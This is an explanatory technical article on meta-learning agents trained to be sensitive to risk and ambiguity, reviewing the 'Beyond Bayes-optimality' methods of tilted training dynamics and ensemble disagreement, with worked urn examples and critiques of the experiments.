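# Beyond Bayes-optimality: meta-learning agents that are sensitive to risk and ambiguity

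## Bayes-optimal agents, risk and ambiguity

Meta-learning trains a machine-learning system on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Systems with memory that are trained this way to earn reward normally learn to maximise their average reward, regardless of how widely the reward varies (risk) or whether the odds are known (ambiguity). In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) changed how the training experience is generated to produce agents that avoid or seek risk or ambiguity. In one method, the training environment shifts outcomes for or against the agent, using the agent's own estimates of their value. In the other, the agent learns how to act when several separately trained networks produce different outputs.

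### Memory-based meta-learning

Memory-based meta-learning trains a single neural network on a distribution of tasks. The network is usually recurrent, so at each step it receives the latest observation and the memory state it produced at the previous step. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) distinguish these systems from gradient-based meta-learners, which fine-tune their weights for each new task. They also trace the development of memory-based systems from small recurrent networks to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent.

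*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) describes the training loop. The program draws a hidden task from a fixed distribution, called the prior, and resets the network's memory. At each step, the network receives its last action and the resulting observation and reward. It then outputs a Q-value for each available action, which estimates the total future reward that follows from taking it. The agent chooses actions more or less at random early in training, and later almost always takes the one with the highest Q-value. The task returns a new observation and reward, and this repeats for a fixed number of steps. After a batch of such episodes, each with a newly drawn task, an optimiser adjusts the weights to make the Q-values more accurate, and the loop starts again. The weights stay fixed after training, so the network can store what it learns about a new task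 only in its memory.

The network is not given the identity of the task the program drew. Suppose the program picks with equal probability between two coins, one landing heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Among all the training episodes that open with a head, four in five involve the heads-heavy coin, so the next toss lands heads in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. To minimise its average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened), the network must output 0.68 after a first head. Applying Bayes' rule to even prior odds and one observed head gives the same probability.

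The same holds for any family of tasks. After a history h, the next outcome x turns up across the training episodes with frequency

Σ_θ P(θ | h) · P(x | θ, h),

where θ is the hidden task and P(θ | h) is the posterior, that is, the prior over tasks after updating on the history. The best possible predictor reproduces this mixture, whether or not it computes a posterior anywhere inside. For an agent that acts, the same weights enter the expected reward of each action. So the policy that earns most on average over the training tasks is also the policy that maximises expected reward given the prior and the observations so far, which is what "Bayes-optimal" means. This covers exploration too, since reward counts over the whole episode and an early step spent on identifying the task can pay for itself later.

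For a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, the correct forecast of heads on the next toss is (heads seen + 1) / (tosses seen + 2). This depends only on the numbers of heads and tails, so head-tail and tail-head should leave a trained network in the same memory state. Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 memory cells on ten-toss sequences, and its states very nearly formed the grid that the formula implies, with one point for each pair of counts.

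The derivation assumes that the network can represent the minimum and that training reaches it. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested how far this holds on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, games in which the player must learn by trial which of two options gives more reward. All the tasks had a computable optimal solution, and the trained networks' predictions and rewards were virtually indistinguishable from the optimum. The researchers also learned a mapping from the networks' memory states to the statistics that a Bayesian agent keeps, and another in the opposite direction, and found that each system could approximately simulate the other. The evidence on internals is weaker than the evidence on behaviour, because untrained networks often scored about as well on the similarity of states.

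Later work found limits to the match between meta-trained and Bayes-optimal agents. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to tasks whose hidden state changes over time and tasks where agents must give up reward to gain information. Agents trained on reward alone often reached near-optimal policies without forming the compact beliefs of a Bayesian agent. They also struggled in an eleven-armed bandit in which one arm gives little reward but reveals which of the other ten gives the most. Agents with an extra module, trained to predict upcoming observations and rewards, learned to use that arm.

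For pure prediction, Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured the gap in bits, using transformers, the architecture behind large language models. One of their tests used the same two coins as above. Over 256 tosses, a Bayesian predictor saves 2.290 bits by knowing that only two biases are possible, and the transformer trained on those two biases saved 2.293. Hidden structure was harder to learn. When each symbol stood for a pair of independent variables, under a code that changed with every sequence, two-layer networks still lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits per symbol after 1,024 symbols, more than the 0.124 lost by a Bayesian predictor that ignores the structure. Eight-layer networks with more training reduced the loss to 0.040, against an optimum of 0.038.

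A network's learned prior can also differ from the one in its training data. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, had trained transformers generate long continuations and used these to infer the distribution over tasks that the networks implicitly assume. For a coin of unknown bias, the recovered prior and posterior were close to the correct ones. But when the training tasks came from a finite collection, enlarging the collection moved the networks towards a prior over a continuous range of tasks, even though the finite collection would have been the better assumption. Bayes-optimality is therefore a good description of what training produces on small, well-covered problems, but a much less safe assumption elsewhere.

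### Four choices between boxes of marbles

A Bayes-optimal agent reduces each option to its expected reward. Economists call such a number a certainty equivalent, meaning the sure payoff that an agent values as much as a given gamble. Taking the expectation is only one way to compute a certainty equivalent, and it discards information that other agents might use.

Risk is uncertainty about an outcome whose probabilities the agent knows or can compute, as with dice or a roulette wheel. Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the probabilities or payoffs are unknown. Grau-Moya and colleagues give the example of which party will hold the US presidency in six years. The distinction between risk and ambiguity goes back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921.

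They illustrate the difference with a game. A player sees two transparent boxes, each with ten coloured marbles, and picks one; a random draw from that box decides the payoff. Three kinds of agent value the boxes differently. Write r(o) for the payoff of outcome o and p(o | a) for its probability after choosing box a. The expected-reward agent uses

Q(a) = Σ_o p(o | a) · r(o).

A risk-sensitive agent can add a term for the variance,

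Q(a) = mean payoff + β × variance of the payoff,

where a negative β makes it risk-averse and a positive β risk-seeking. An ambiguity-averse agent keeps a set Δ of several priors over possible worlds θ and values each box by the least favourable of them:

Q(a) = min over p in Δ of Σ_θ p(θ) Σ_o p(o | θ, a) · r(o).

In the simplest choice, the left box has a mean payoff of −0.4 and the right box +0.4, both with a variance of 0.84. These figures are consistent with three winning marbles (+1) and seven losing ones (−1) on the left, and the reverse on the right. All three agents choose the right box. For example, an agent with β = −1 values the left box at −1.24 and the right box at −0.44.

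Next, the left box gives a certain reward of 0, and the right box holds five marbles worth +1 and five worth −1. Both boxes have a mean reward of 0, so the expected-reward agent is indifferent. The ambiguity-averse agent is also indifferent because the odds are known. The risk-averse agent subtracts the right box's variance of 1 from its mean, so it chooses the left box.

If the payoffs of all ten marbles on the right are hidden, their expectation and variance are undefined without a prior. The ambiguity-averse agent can still decide by considering the worst case across its set of priors. If that set includes a prior under which every marble pays −1, the right box is worth −1 in the worst case, so the agent goes left. Revealing four of the ten payoffs creates a mixture of risk and ambiguity, and the agent still goes left. As more payoffs are revealed, the priors in the set converge, the worst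 case differs less from the others, and ambiguity becomes ordinary risk.

One could object that a Bayesian would adopt a prior, for example that each unknown marble is equally likely to pay −1, 0 or +1. The table adds two agents that do so.

| Agent | −0.4 or +0.4 | Sure 0 or even gamble | Sure 0 or ten unknown payoffs | Sure 0 or six unknown payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | right | indifferent | undefined | undefined |
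| Risk-averse | right | left | undefined | undefined |
| Expected reward, with prior | right | indifferent | indifferent | indifferent |
| Risk-averse, with prior | right | left | left | left |
| Ambiguity-averse | right | indifferent | left | left |

Grau-Moya and colleagues give a variance of 20/3 for the box of ten unknown payoffs under this prior. That is the variance of the sum of all ten marbles, but the player draws only one, and a single draw has a variance of 2/3. Correcting this does not change any of the choices in the table, but it changes a comparison between boxes. A single draw from the even gamble has a variance of 1. A risk-averse agent that replaces the missing information with this prior, and adds no penalty for ignorance, should therefore prefer the unknown box to the even gamble, whose contents it knows.

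### Ellsberg's argument

No other row of the table matches the ambiguity-averse one, and Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that risk alone cannot account for ambiguity aversion. The four choices are not enough to establish this, because an expected-reward agent with a more pessimistic prior, under which unknown marbles are more likely to lose than to win, would also choose right, indifferent, left, left. Grau-Moya and colleagues also appeal to a thought experiment published by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, which rules out that explanation.

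One urn holds five green and five red marbles, and another holds ten green and red marbles in an unknown mix. Drawing green pays +1 and drawing red pays −1. Many people choose the urn with the known mix, and still choose it after the two colours swap payoffs. Let p be the probability that an agent assigns to drawing green from the unknown urn. The known urn has an expected payoff of 0 both before and after the swap. The unknown urn has an expected payoff of 2p − 1 before the swap, so preferring the known urn requires p < 1/2. After the swap, the unknown urn's expected payoff is 1 − 2p, so the same preference requires p > 1/2, and no single value of p is consistent with both choices. For example, an agent with p = 0.3 values the unknown urn at −0.4 before the swap and +0.4 after it, so it should switch to the unknown urn.

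Aversion to variance does not explain a preference for the known urn, because lopsided odds lower the variance of a draw, which favours the unknown urn both before and after the winning colour is swapped. An agent that holds several priors and judges by the worst case does keep choosing the known urn. If p ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the unknown urn's worst-case expected payoff is −0.4 whichever colour wins.

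### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

Economists disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is rational. On one view, which Grau-Moya and colleagues associate with a 2009 critique by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, an agent that cannot settle on a prior over conflicting interpretations is irrational. Ellsberg's urns lend this some support. A player who can choose the winning colour can pick it by tossing a fair coin and win half the time whatever the unknown urn contains, so paying to avoid that urn would be a waste. Some people seem to reason this way. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which paying subjects for one randomly selected decision, which works much like the coin, roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion. But the coin does not help with the box of unknown payoffs, because there is no opposite bet to randomise with.

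Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler took the opposing view, also in 2009. As Grau-Moya and colleagues summarize it, they argued that acting confidently on an entirely made-up prior does not seem sensible. Asked whether "Cydophines" are also "Abordites", someone who has never seen either word could say 50%, but "I don't know" is closer to the truth. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that ambiguity may amount to the possibility that the agent's list of hypotheses is incomplete, since a prior over that list cannot represent what is missing from it.

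To measure the loss from a wrong prior, Feder and Urbanke scrambled the symbols of a source so that it no longer belonged to the family their transformer had trained on. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer was still losing 2.309 bits per symbol relative to a predictor that knew the source, and the Bayesian predictor with the training prior was losing 2.299. More data could not close the gap because no source in the prior fit the scrambled one. This result is a good reason to want an agent that detects when its hypotheses fail, but it does not yet justify making the agent assume the worst.

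Dembo and colleagues tested theories of how people actually choose, using existing data from 154 subjects. Each subject made 50 decisions about how to divide a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in a different state. One state had a known probability of 1/3; the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. Subjects could avoid the ambiguity by buying equal amounts of the two assets whose probabilities of paying out were unknown. For each theory, the researchers calculated how much of the budget they had to disregard before a subject's decisions fitted it, with a score of 1 for a perfect fit.

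Nobody fitted expected utility perfectly, and only 20 subjects were perfectly consistent with maximising any utility function. Expected utility with equal odds on the three states scored above 0.9 for 28.6% of subjects. The broad class of theories with multiple priors did so for 68.2%, though that figure is an upper bound because the class also allows ambiguity-seeking. A specific model of ambiguity attitudes, which weights the better and worse of the two uncertain payoffs, fitted 42.9% of subjects better than a theory that keeps a single probability distribution but drops the expected-utility formula. The single-distribution theory fitted better for 44.8%. The average subject was mildly ambiguity-averse.

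Grau-Moya and colleagues take human aversion to ambiguity as a sign that it can be an advantage, especially where safety is at stake. But people are so evenly divided in their attitudes to ambiguity that their behaviour is weak evidence for building any one attitude into an agent.

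## Risk: training in an environment that reacts to the agent's values

Grau-Moya and colleagues make an agent risk-averse without changing the reward or the learning algorithm. During training, they make the outcomes the agent values least happen more often than they really would. To make an agent risk-seeking, they make those outcomes rarer.

### Friendly and adversarial environments

The idea grew out of work on bandits. Ortega, Kim and Lee (2015), in *Reactive bandits with attitude*, studied bandits that adapt to the player, with one parameter setting how cooperative or adversarial they are. Their model assumed normally distributed payoffs. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, adapted it to games with a finite set of moves.

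In their game, the agent commits to a strategy, which may be random, and the environment has a default probability Q(z) for each of its own moves z. The environment then departs from the default according to

P(z) ∝ Q(z) · exp(β · U(z)),

where U(z) is the agent's expected payoff when the environment plays z. A positive β makes the moves that help the agent more likely, which Ortega and Legg call a friendly environment. A negative β makes those moves less likely, so the environment is adversarial. At zero the environment ignores the agent.

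The paper illustrates this with a bandit that places a reward behind one of two arms, by default behind the first arm 40% of the time. One player chose by tossing a fair coin 1,000 times. Another pulled the first arm 500 times and then the second arm 500 times. An indifferent bandit rewards both players in about half the rounds. Hedging does better when the bandit is adversarial. At β = −2, the formula still gives the coin-tosser a reward in half the rounds, but the predictable player in only about 13% of them. Commitment does better when the bandit is friendly, and at β = 1 the predictable player's share rises to about 72%.

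In another experiment, Ortega and Legg connected this to risk using a four-armed bandit with roughly normally distributed payoffs. The means rose from −0.2 to 0.2 across the arms while the standard deviations fell from 2 to 1, so the arm with the highest mean was also the least variable. With β near zero, the optimal strategy was to pull that arm almost every time. In an adversarial environment, the agent had to spread its choices across the arms. In a friendly one, it settled on a single arm, but as β grew, it switched to one with a lower mean and a higher variance.

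This happens because the game penalizes the environment for departing from its default probabilities, and the penalty for a given shift is smaller when the distribution is wider. Moving the mean of a normal distribution by a distance d incurs a penalty of d² / (2 × variance). A shift of 1 therefore incurs a penalty of 0.5 for an arm with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.125 for an arm with a standard deviation of 2. As a result, the environment can change the mean payoff of a high-variance arm the most, raising it if friendly and lowering it if adversarial. This makes the agent sensitive to variance even though its payoff contains no term for variance.

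### Tilting the outcomes

Ortega and Legg calculated optimal strategies for games with a single round and a known table of payoffs. Grau-Moya and colleagues apply the same exponential weighting to training that runs over many steps, with the agent's own value estimates in place of the table. The environment's probabilities become

P_β(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · exp(β · V(s′)) / Σ_x P(x | s, a) · exp(β · V(x)).

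Here P(s′ | s, a) is the true probability that action a in situation s leads to outcome s′, and V(s′) is the agent's current estimate of the immediate and future reward from that outcome. The sum in the denominator runs over all possible outcomes x and makes the reweighted probabilities, called the tilted dynamics, add up to 1.

Listing every possible outcome is often impractical, so the training procedure, Algorithm 1, approximates the tilt with samples:

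1. The agent chooses an action.
2. The simulator draws ten candidate next states from the true dynamics.
3. The agent's network estimates the value of each candidate, and the program computes exp(β × value) as its weight.
4. The program picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the episode continues from there.
5. The program stores the chosen transition and trains the network on stored experience with R2D2, a Q-learning algorithm for networks with memory.

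The pseudocode leaves β out of the exponent, but the formula in the text includes it. With β = 0, all ten candidates have equal weight, and the procedure reduces to ordinary meta-learning. The network trains only on the chosen candidate, so nothing in its training data shows that the other nine existed.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also considered a simpler rule, which draws two candidates and keeps the better one, or the worse one for a cautious agent. They dropped it as too extreme, because its effect depends only on which candidate is better, not on the size of the difference. If two outcomes are equally likely and worth +0.05 and −0.05, keeping the worse of two draws cuts the probability of the better outcome from 50% to 25%, just as it would if they were worth +50 and −50. The exponential weights at β = −1 reduce it only to 47.5%, and the designer can make the effect as mild as desired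 by moving β closer to 0.

The tilt also differs from Ortega and Legg's game in its timing. In their game, the environment reacts to the agent's strategy before the agent draws an action from it, so the agent can protect itself by randomising. In Algorithm 1, the program distorts the outcome after the agent has acted, so randomising gives no protection. This suits R2D2, whose agents randomise only to explore.

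### What the agent learns to value

For a single decision, the agent's Q-value approaches the average payoff under the tilted probabilities:

tilted mean = E[v · exp(βv)] / E[exp(βv)],

where v is the payoff and E is the average under the true probabilities. When β is small, exp(βv) is close to 1 + βv. Substituting this gives

(E[v] + β · E[v²]) / (1 + β · E[v]).

Dividing by 1 + β · E[v] is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − β · E[v]. Multiplying out and dropping the terms in β² leaves

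E[v] + β · (E[v²] − E[v]²) = mean + β × variance.

This is the formula for the risk-sensitive agent that chose between boxes of marbles in the previous section. It holds only to first order, meaning for small β.

The approximation becomes less accurate when β is larger in magnitude. For example, suppose an urn holds five green marbles worth +1 and five red marbles worth −1, and β = −1. Green gets a weight of exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 and red a weight of exp(1) ≈ 2.72, so the probability of green falls from 0.5 to 0.37 / (0.37 + 2.72) ≈ 0.12. The tilted mean is therefore 0.12 − 0.88 = −0.76. The first-order estimate, the mean plus β times the variance, is 0 − 1 = −1, which is too low.

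Economists and control theorists more often use a different certainty equivalent, the free energy:

F = (1/β) · log E[exp(βv)].

*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes β in this formula as the agent's distrust of its model of the payoffs. The free energy approaches the worst possible payoff as β falls towards minus infinity and the best as β rises towards plus infinity. For the urn, the free energy is −0.43.

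An appendix by Grau-Moya and colleagues relates the free energy to the tilt through a game. For a negative β, an imaginary opponent picks new outcome probabilities q to make the agent's average payoff as low as possible, but pays a penalty for moving away from the true probabilities p:

minimise over q: E_q[v] + (1/|β|) · KL(q ‖ p).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q departs from p. The opponent's best choice is the tilted dynamics, and the value of the game, including the penalty, is the free energy. For the urn, the average payoff is −0.76 and the penalty is 0.33, which add up to −0.43. But in training the agent receives only the payoffs, without the added 0.33, so it learns a value near −0.76. This is why Grau-Moya and colleagues caution that their agents do not learn the free energy exactly.

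For normally distributed payoffs, Delétang and colleagues show that the free energy is exactly mean + β/2 × variance, while the mean of the tilted distribution is exactly mean + β × variance. The difference is harmless in this case because an agent trained on tilted outcomes ranks single gambles like a free-energy agent with twice the β.

With other payoffs the difference can be serious. Suppose the five green marbles pay +3 instead of +1, and the red ones still pay −1. No marble pays less than before, yet the tilted mean falls, because the tilt reduces the weight of larger payoffs more.

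| Value of the urn at β = −1 | Green +1, red −1 | Green +3, red −1 |
|---|---|---|
| True mean | 0 | 1 |
| Mean + β × variance | −1 | −3 |
| Tilted mean, exact | −0.76 | −0.93 |
| Tilted mean, ten candidates | −0.72 | −0.91 |
| Free energy | −0.43 | −0.33 |

Only the true mean and the free energy rank the urn with the larger prize higher. An agent that accurately learned the tilted means would choose the urn with the smaller prize, which is a mistake rather than a form of caution.

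The table also shows that using ten candidates tilts the odds less than the exact formula does. The probability of drawing green from the first urn falls to about 0.14 instead of 0.12. This gap is small, but it widens for rare events because the program cannot select an outcome that is missing from the ten candidates. An outcome with a true probability of 1% appears among them in only 9.6% of steps, so the agent encounters it in at most that share of training steps, however negative β is. The exact formula has no such limit. Ten candidates may therefore be too few for an agent that should avoid rare disasters.

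### Experiments with urns

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the method on choices between urns of ten marbles. In Experiment 1 the agents could see the contents, which was enough to work out the odds. In Experiment 2 they had to discover the contents from draws over 20 steps. The researchers trained five agents for each condition and tested them on 66 urn contents. Each plot covers 33,000 decisions, or 100 per agent for each urn content.

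In both experiments, agents trained with a negative β tended to prefer urns with less variable payoffs, and those trained with a positive β tended to prefer more variable ones, as intended. The paper presents these results as colour plots, which show the direction of the effect much more clearly than its size.

Agents trained with β = 0 should be indifferent between two urns with the same mean, whatever their variances. They were not perfectly indifferent, so some of the apparent attitude to risk comes from training error. The fairest comparison for a risk-averse agent is therefore the trained β = 0 agent, not the theoretical line of indifference.

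In Experiment 2, the agents also tended to choose the certain urn early on, when they had seen few draws. This is a natural choice for a cautious agent, but it has a drawback over 20 steps because drawing from the certain urn reveals nothing about the other one. An agent that stays with the certain urn may never find out that the other is better.

Delétang and colleagues, including several of the same DeepMind researchers, had already found similar behaviour with a different method. They meta-trained agents on a bandit with one arm that had a guaranteed payoff and a risky arm whose payoff had a variance of 0.5, then examined the agents' choices in the last of 20 rounds. As β rose from −1 to 1, the agents mostly shifted from choosing the risky arm only if its average payoff was higher than the guaranteed one to choosing it even if its average payoff was lower. The β = 0 agent was slightly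 risk-averse, which the researchers attributed to random exploration during training. The risk-averse agents also chose almost at random over a wide range of payoffs. The researchers had no clear explanation for this, but suspected that these agents were treating the bandit as an adversary and hedging.

The researchers also trained agents without memory to cross a grid to a reward worth one point, in a wind that blew them off course half the time. The agents lost a point for each step in water. The time they spent in water rose steadily with β. The risk-neutral agent earned the highest average return, and the most cautious one, at β = −0.8, took the longest route and sometimes failed to reach the reward.

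### Is this beyond Bayes-optimality?

R2D2 trains all the urn agents to maximise expected reward. When β is nonzero, the expectation is over a distorted environment, so training produces an agent that is close to Bayes-optimal for that environment but has to act in the real one. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) derives this kind of equivalence in general form. It shows that an agent that maximises the free energy at each step behaves like one that maximises expected reward while an opponent alters the dynamics subject to a KL penalty.

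The distortion can also cover the agent's uncertainty about which task it faces. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a related measure of risk, the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, and has an adversary perturb the transitions that an agent expects given its beliefs about the task. This is equivalent to perturbing both the prior over tasks and the dynamics of each task, so a risk-averse agent can be read as a Bayesian agent with pessimistic beliefs.

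However, those beliefs have to change with the payoffs. As with Ellsberg's urns, no fixed probability of drawing green could make the agent pessimistic both before and after the two colours swap payoffs. The tilt can, because it always lowers the probability of whichever colour pays, so the agent values the even urn at −0.76 either way. The method therefore does more than give the agent a pessimistic prior.

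Rosas and colleagues explain that a free-energy agent can also be described without false beliefs, by keeping the true probabilities and putting its attitude to risk into a curved utility function. With β = −1, the free energy ranks gambles in the same order as the expectation of −exp(−payoff), a utility that rises more and more slowly as the payoff grows. This is standard expected-utility theory, which Bayesians accept. The free-energy agent is "beyond Bayes-optimality" only because Grau-Moya and colleagues define Bayes-optimal agents as maximising expected reward, with every unit of reward counting equally.

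The agents that Algorithm 1 trains depart from expected utility, but not in a desirable way. They can prefer the urn paying +1 or −1 to the urn paying +3 or −1, which no agent maximizing expected utility would do if its utility rises with the payoff. The claim to go beyond Bayes is therefore weak for risk. The method does offer a practical way to give an agent an attitude to risk without changing its reward or its learning algorithm.

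### What the method requires

Algorithm 1 needs a simulator that can return to the same situation and sample the outcome of the same action ten times. This is easy with urns and many games, but with a robot or a hospital patient, each action yields only one outcome. Once trained, the agent no longer needs the simulator.

Delétang and colleagues avoid resampling by changing the learning rule so that one outcome per action is enough. An ordinary rule moves the value estimate by a fixed fraction of the error, which is the outcome minus the estimate. Their rule multiplies that step by 2 / (1 + exp(−β × error)). At β = −1, an outcome one point worse than expected moves the estimate 1.46 times as far as usual, and an outcome one point better moves it 0.54 times as far. For normally distributed payoffs, the estimate settles at the free energy. In a test with uniformly distributed payoffs, it settled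 at a different value, although it still rose with β.

Optimising the exponential directly is another option, but a large exponent can cause numerical overflow. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) identifies this kind of numerical instability as an obstacle for methods that learn without a model of the environment, and adds mechanisms to stabilise training. Algorithm 1 is less prone to it because only the ratios between the ten weights matter, so a program can subtract the largest exponent from all ten exponents before taking exponentials.

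Designers who control only which tasks the agent trains on can still make it more cautious. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) trains a meta-learning agent more often on the tasks where it earns the least. This improved returns on the hardest tasks in navigation and continuous-control benchmarks, and in some experiments also raised the average return. But the objective averages the returns within each task before comparing tasks. It therefore protects the agent against drawing a bad task but leaves it indifferent to a fair gamble within a task, which is the kind of risk that Algorithm 1 addresses.

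Choosing β takes trial and error. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the weights as multiplying β by ten, so a value that produces mild caution in one environment may produce extreme caution in another. Grau-Moya and colleagues also train a separate agent for each β, so changing the attitude to risk requires training a new agent. This retraining is probably avoidable. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one language model across a range of risk levels, with the level as an extra input, so users can choose it when they run the model. The urn agents could receive β in the same way, but one network would then have to learn accurate values for many distorted worlds.

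## Ambiguity: learning what to do when an ensemble disagrees

The tilt in Algorithm 1 can only reweight outcomes that occur in training, so it gives an agent no guidance about anything left out, such as a marble of a new colour. For such cases, Grau-Moya and colleagues use a second method, which they compare to taking advice from a committee whose members agree on familiar matters but disagree on new ones. An agent that has often received conflicting advice can learn how to act on it.

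### Three sets of situations

The method divides the situations an agent can face into three sets:

- **Familiar situations.** Every member of the ensemble trains on these. In the urn experiments, they are urns with white, green and red marbles.
- **Ambiguous situations seen in training.** The ensemble never trains on these, but the meta-policy does. They include blue marbles.
- **Ambiguous situations new at test.** These include yellow marbles, which neither the ensemble nor the meta-policy has encountered.

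In familiar situations, the members should produce nearly the same Q-values because they all approximate the same Bayes-optimal solution. Their training does not determine what they output for blue or yellow marbles, so those outputs depend on each network's random initial weights. The meta-policy learns from the blue marbles what to do when the members disagree, and should then do the same with the yellow ones.

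### Algorithm 2

The training procedure works as follows:

1. The researchers train 20 agents separately on the familiar tasks with R2D2, then freeze their weights.
2. The program draws a task, which may include blue marbles, and resets the memories of the 20 agents and of the meta-policy.
3. At each step, every agent computes a Q-value for each available action from the observation and its own memory.
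4. The program passes these Q-values, or a summary of them, to the meta-policy, along with the last action and reward.
5. The meta-policy chooses an action, and the environment responds with its true, untilted probabilities.
6. R2D2 trains the meta-policy on the stored experience to maximise expected reward.

The pseudocode draws tasks only from the ambiguous set, but according to the text, the meta-policy also needs familiar tasks so that it learns to follow the ensemble when the members agree.

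With two urns and 20 agents, the ensemble produces 40 Q-values per step. The program reduces them to four numbers, the mean and standard deviation for each urn, because the full list could reveal which situation the agent is in. For example, one pattern of 40 values might occur only when an urn holds six blue marbles. The meta-policy could memorise that this pattern goes with low reward, but that would not help with yellow marbles, which produce different patterns.

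Letting the meta-policy see the urns directly would make this worse. It could learn that blue marbles give a reward of −1, which predicts reward better than the ensemble's disagreement does, and ignore the ensemble altogether. It would then have no useful rule for yellow marbles. But if the meta-policy can't see the situation, it can't avoid novelty in one context and seek it in another. Grau-Moya and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

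### Urns with a new colour

In Experiment 3, the agents could see the contents of both urns and chose once. At test, the left urn held ten white marbles, worth 0, and the right urn held a mix of green, red and yellow ones. The researchers trained separate meta-policies with blue marbles worth −1, 0, +1 or +2.

The ensemble's mean Q-value was high for urns with many green marbles and low for urns with many red ones. The ensemble members' Q-values spread further apart as the number of yellow marbles increased. With more yellow marbles, the meta-policies chose the certain urn more often if blue had given a reward of −1, and less often if it had given +1 or +2.

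This is what one would expect from an agent that treats yellow marbles as if they were blue. Such an agent values the right urn at

(green − red + b × yellow) / 10,

where b is the payoff of a blue marble in training. An urn with four green, two red and four yellow marbles is then worth −0.2 if b = −1, and 0.2, 0.6 or 1.0 if b is 0, +1 or +2. Only the agent trained with b = −1 should prefer the certain urn.

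Yellow marbles are also less novel than they seem. Each colour has its own input to the network, and the inputs for blue and yellow are always zero while the ensemble trains. Their weights therefore receive no training signal and keep their random initial values. This makes blue and yellow statistically interchangeable for the ensemble, so a meta-policy that has learned to handle one should handle the other with little trouble. The experiment shows that a meta-policy can learn to use disagreement, but it is an easy test of whether what it learns generalises to new situations.

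Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives how large this kind of disagreement is in linear models. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of α, the ensemble's predictions for an input have a variance of

α² × (length of the part of the input that training leaves undetermined)².

For a linear model that receives the number of marbles of each colour, the undetermined part is the number of yellow marbles, so the standard deviation is α times that number. This matches the growth in Experiment 3. But the programmer chooses α, and its value doesn't depend on how uncertain the payoffs are. The meta-policy can compensate by learning from blue marbles how the size of the spread relates to reward. This works only if new situations produce spreads similar to those of the blue marbles.

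In Experiment 4, as in Experiment 2, the agents had to discover the urns' contents by drawing from them. They always drew from the certain urn first, which Grau-Moya and colleagues consider a smart strategy because its marbles are all alike, so one draw reveals its contents. Novelty does not explain this first choice, because the ensemble's training episodes also began with no information about the urns. In later steps, agents trained with a payoff of −1 for blue mostly chose the certain urn, and those trained with higher payoffs chose the other urn more often.

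The paper's text contradicts its figure caption on this result. According to the text, the ambiguity-averse agents mostly chose the ambiguous urn, shown in blue in the plot, but the caption labels blue as the certain urn. The caption is almost certainly right, because it matches the colour code of the other plots and an ambiguity-averse agent should prefer the certain urn.

Revealing payoffs turned ambiguity into risk with the boxes. If drawing marbles did the same here, the differently trained agents should have made more similar choices over time, but the paper describes no such convergence. It also does not state the payoff for yellow marbles, which matters because the agents receive their last reward as an input and could learn from it.

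### A grid world with grey marbles

Experiment 5 tested the method in a larger environment. The agent moved around a room of 64 accessible tiles containing 20 marbles of random colours, and could see two tiles in every direction. Episodes lasted 80 steps, usually long enough for the agent to collect every marble it sought. The ensemble trained with green marbles worth +1 and red ones worth −1. One meta-policy also trained with blue marbles worth +1, and another with blue marbles worth −1. The test added grey marbles, which were new to both the ensemble and the meta-policies. Results were averaged over 200 random starting layouts.

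The ambiguity-seeking agent, trained on good blue marbles, picked up more grey marbles than the ambiguity-averse agent, trained on bad blue ones. The ambiguity-averse agent also collected slightly fewer green marbles. Grau-Moya and colleagues explain that avoiding both red and grey marbles makes the green ones harder to reach. The Decoder's *Deepmind shows how AI can deal with uncertainty*, a news report on the paper, notes that the ambiguity-seeking agent also collected more red marbles. The difference may therefore partly reflect a general willingness to pick up marbles rather than a specific response to unfamiliar ones.

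In this experiment the meta-policy received all 80 raw Q-values, one from each of 20 agents for each of four directions, so nothing prevented these values from revealing which situation the agent was in. Grau-Moya and colleagues also report that the meta-policy detected ambiguity partly from the mean of the Q-values, when it differed from the values seen in training. A single network could provide a similar cue, so the experiment does not establish that disagreement drove the agents' behaviour. Training another meta-policy on the Q-values of one network would help settle this, but the paper reports no such comparison.

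### Ambiguity aversion or a learned expectation?

R2D2 trains the meta-policy to maximise expected reward. If blue marbles always pay −1, avoiding urns on which the ensemble disagrees is the best policy for the training tasks. The agent may therefore avoid yellow marbles because it expects them to pay −1, rather than because it does not know what they pay.

Experiment 3 cannot distinguish between these explanations. An agent that judges by the worst of several priors also values the urn with four green, two red and four yellow marbles at −0.2, if those priors allow a yellow marble to pay anything from −1 to +1. A better test would make blue marbles pay +1 in half of the training episodes and −1 in the other half, without telling the agent which. Their average payoff would be 0, so a well-trained meta-policy should learn to be indifferent to them, but an agent that dislikes ambiguity as such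 should still avoid them.

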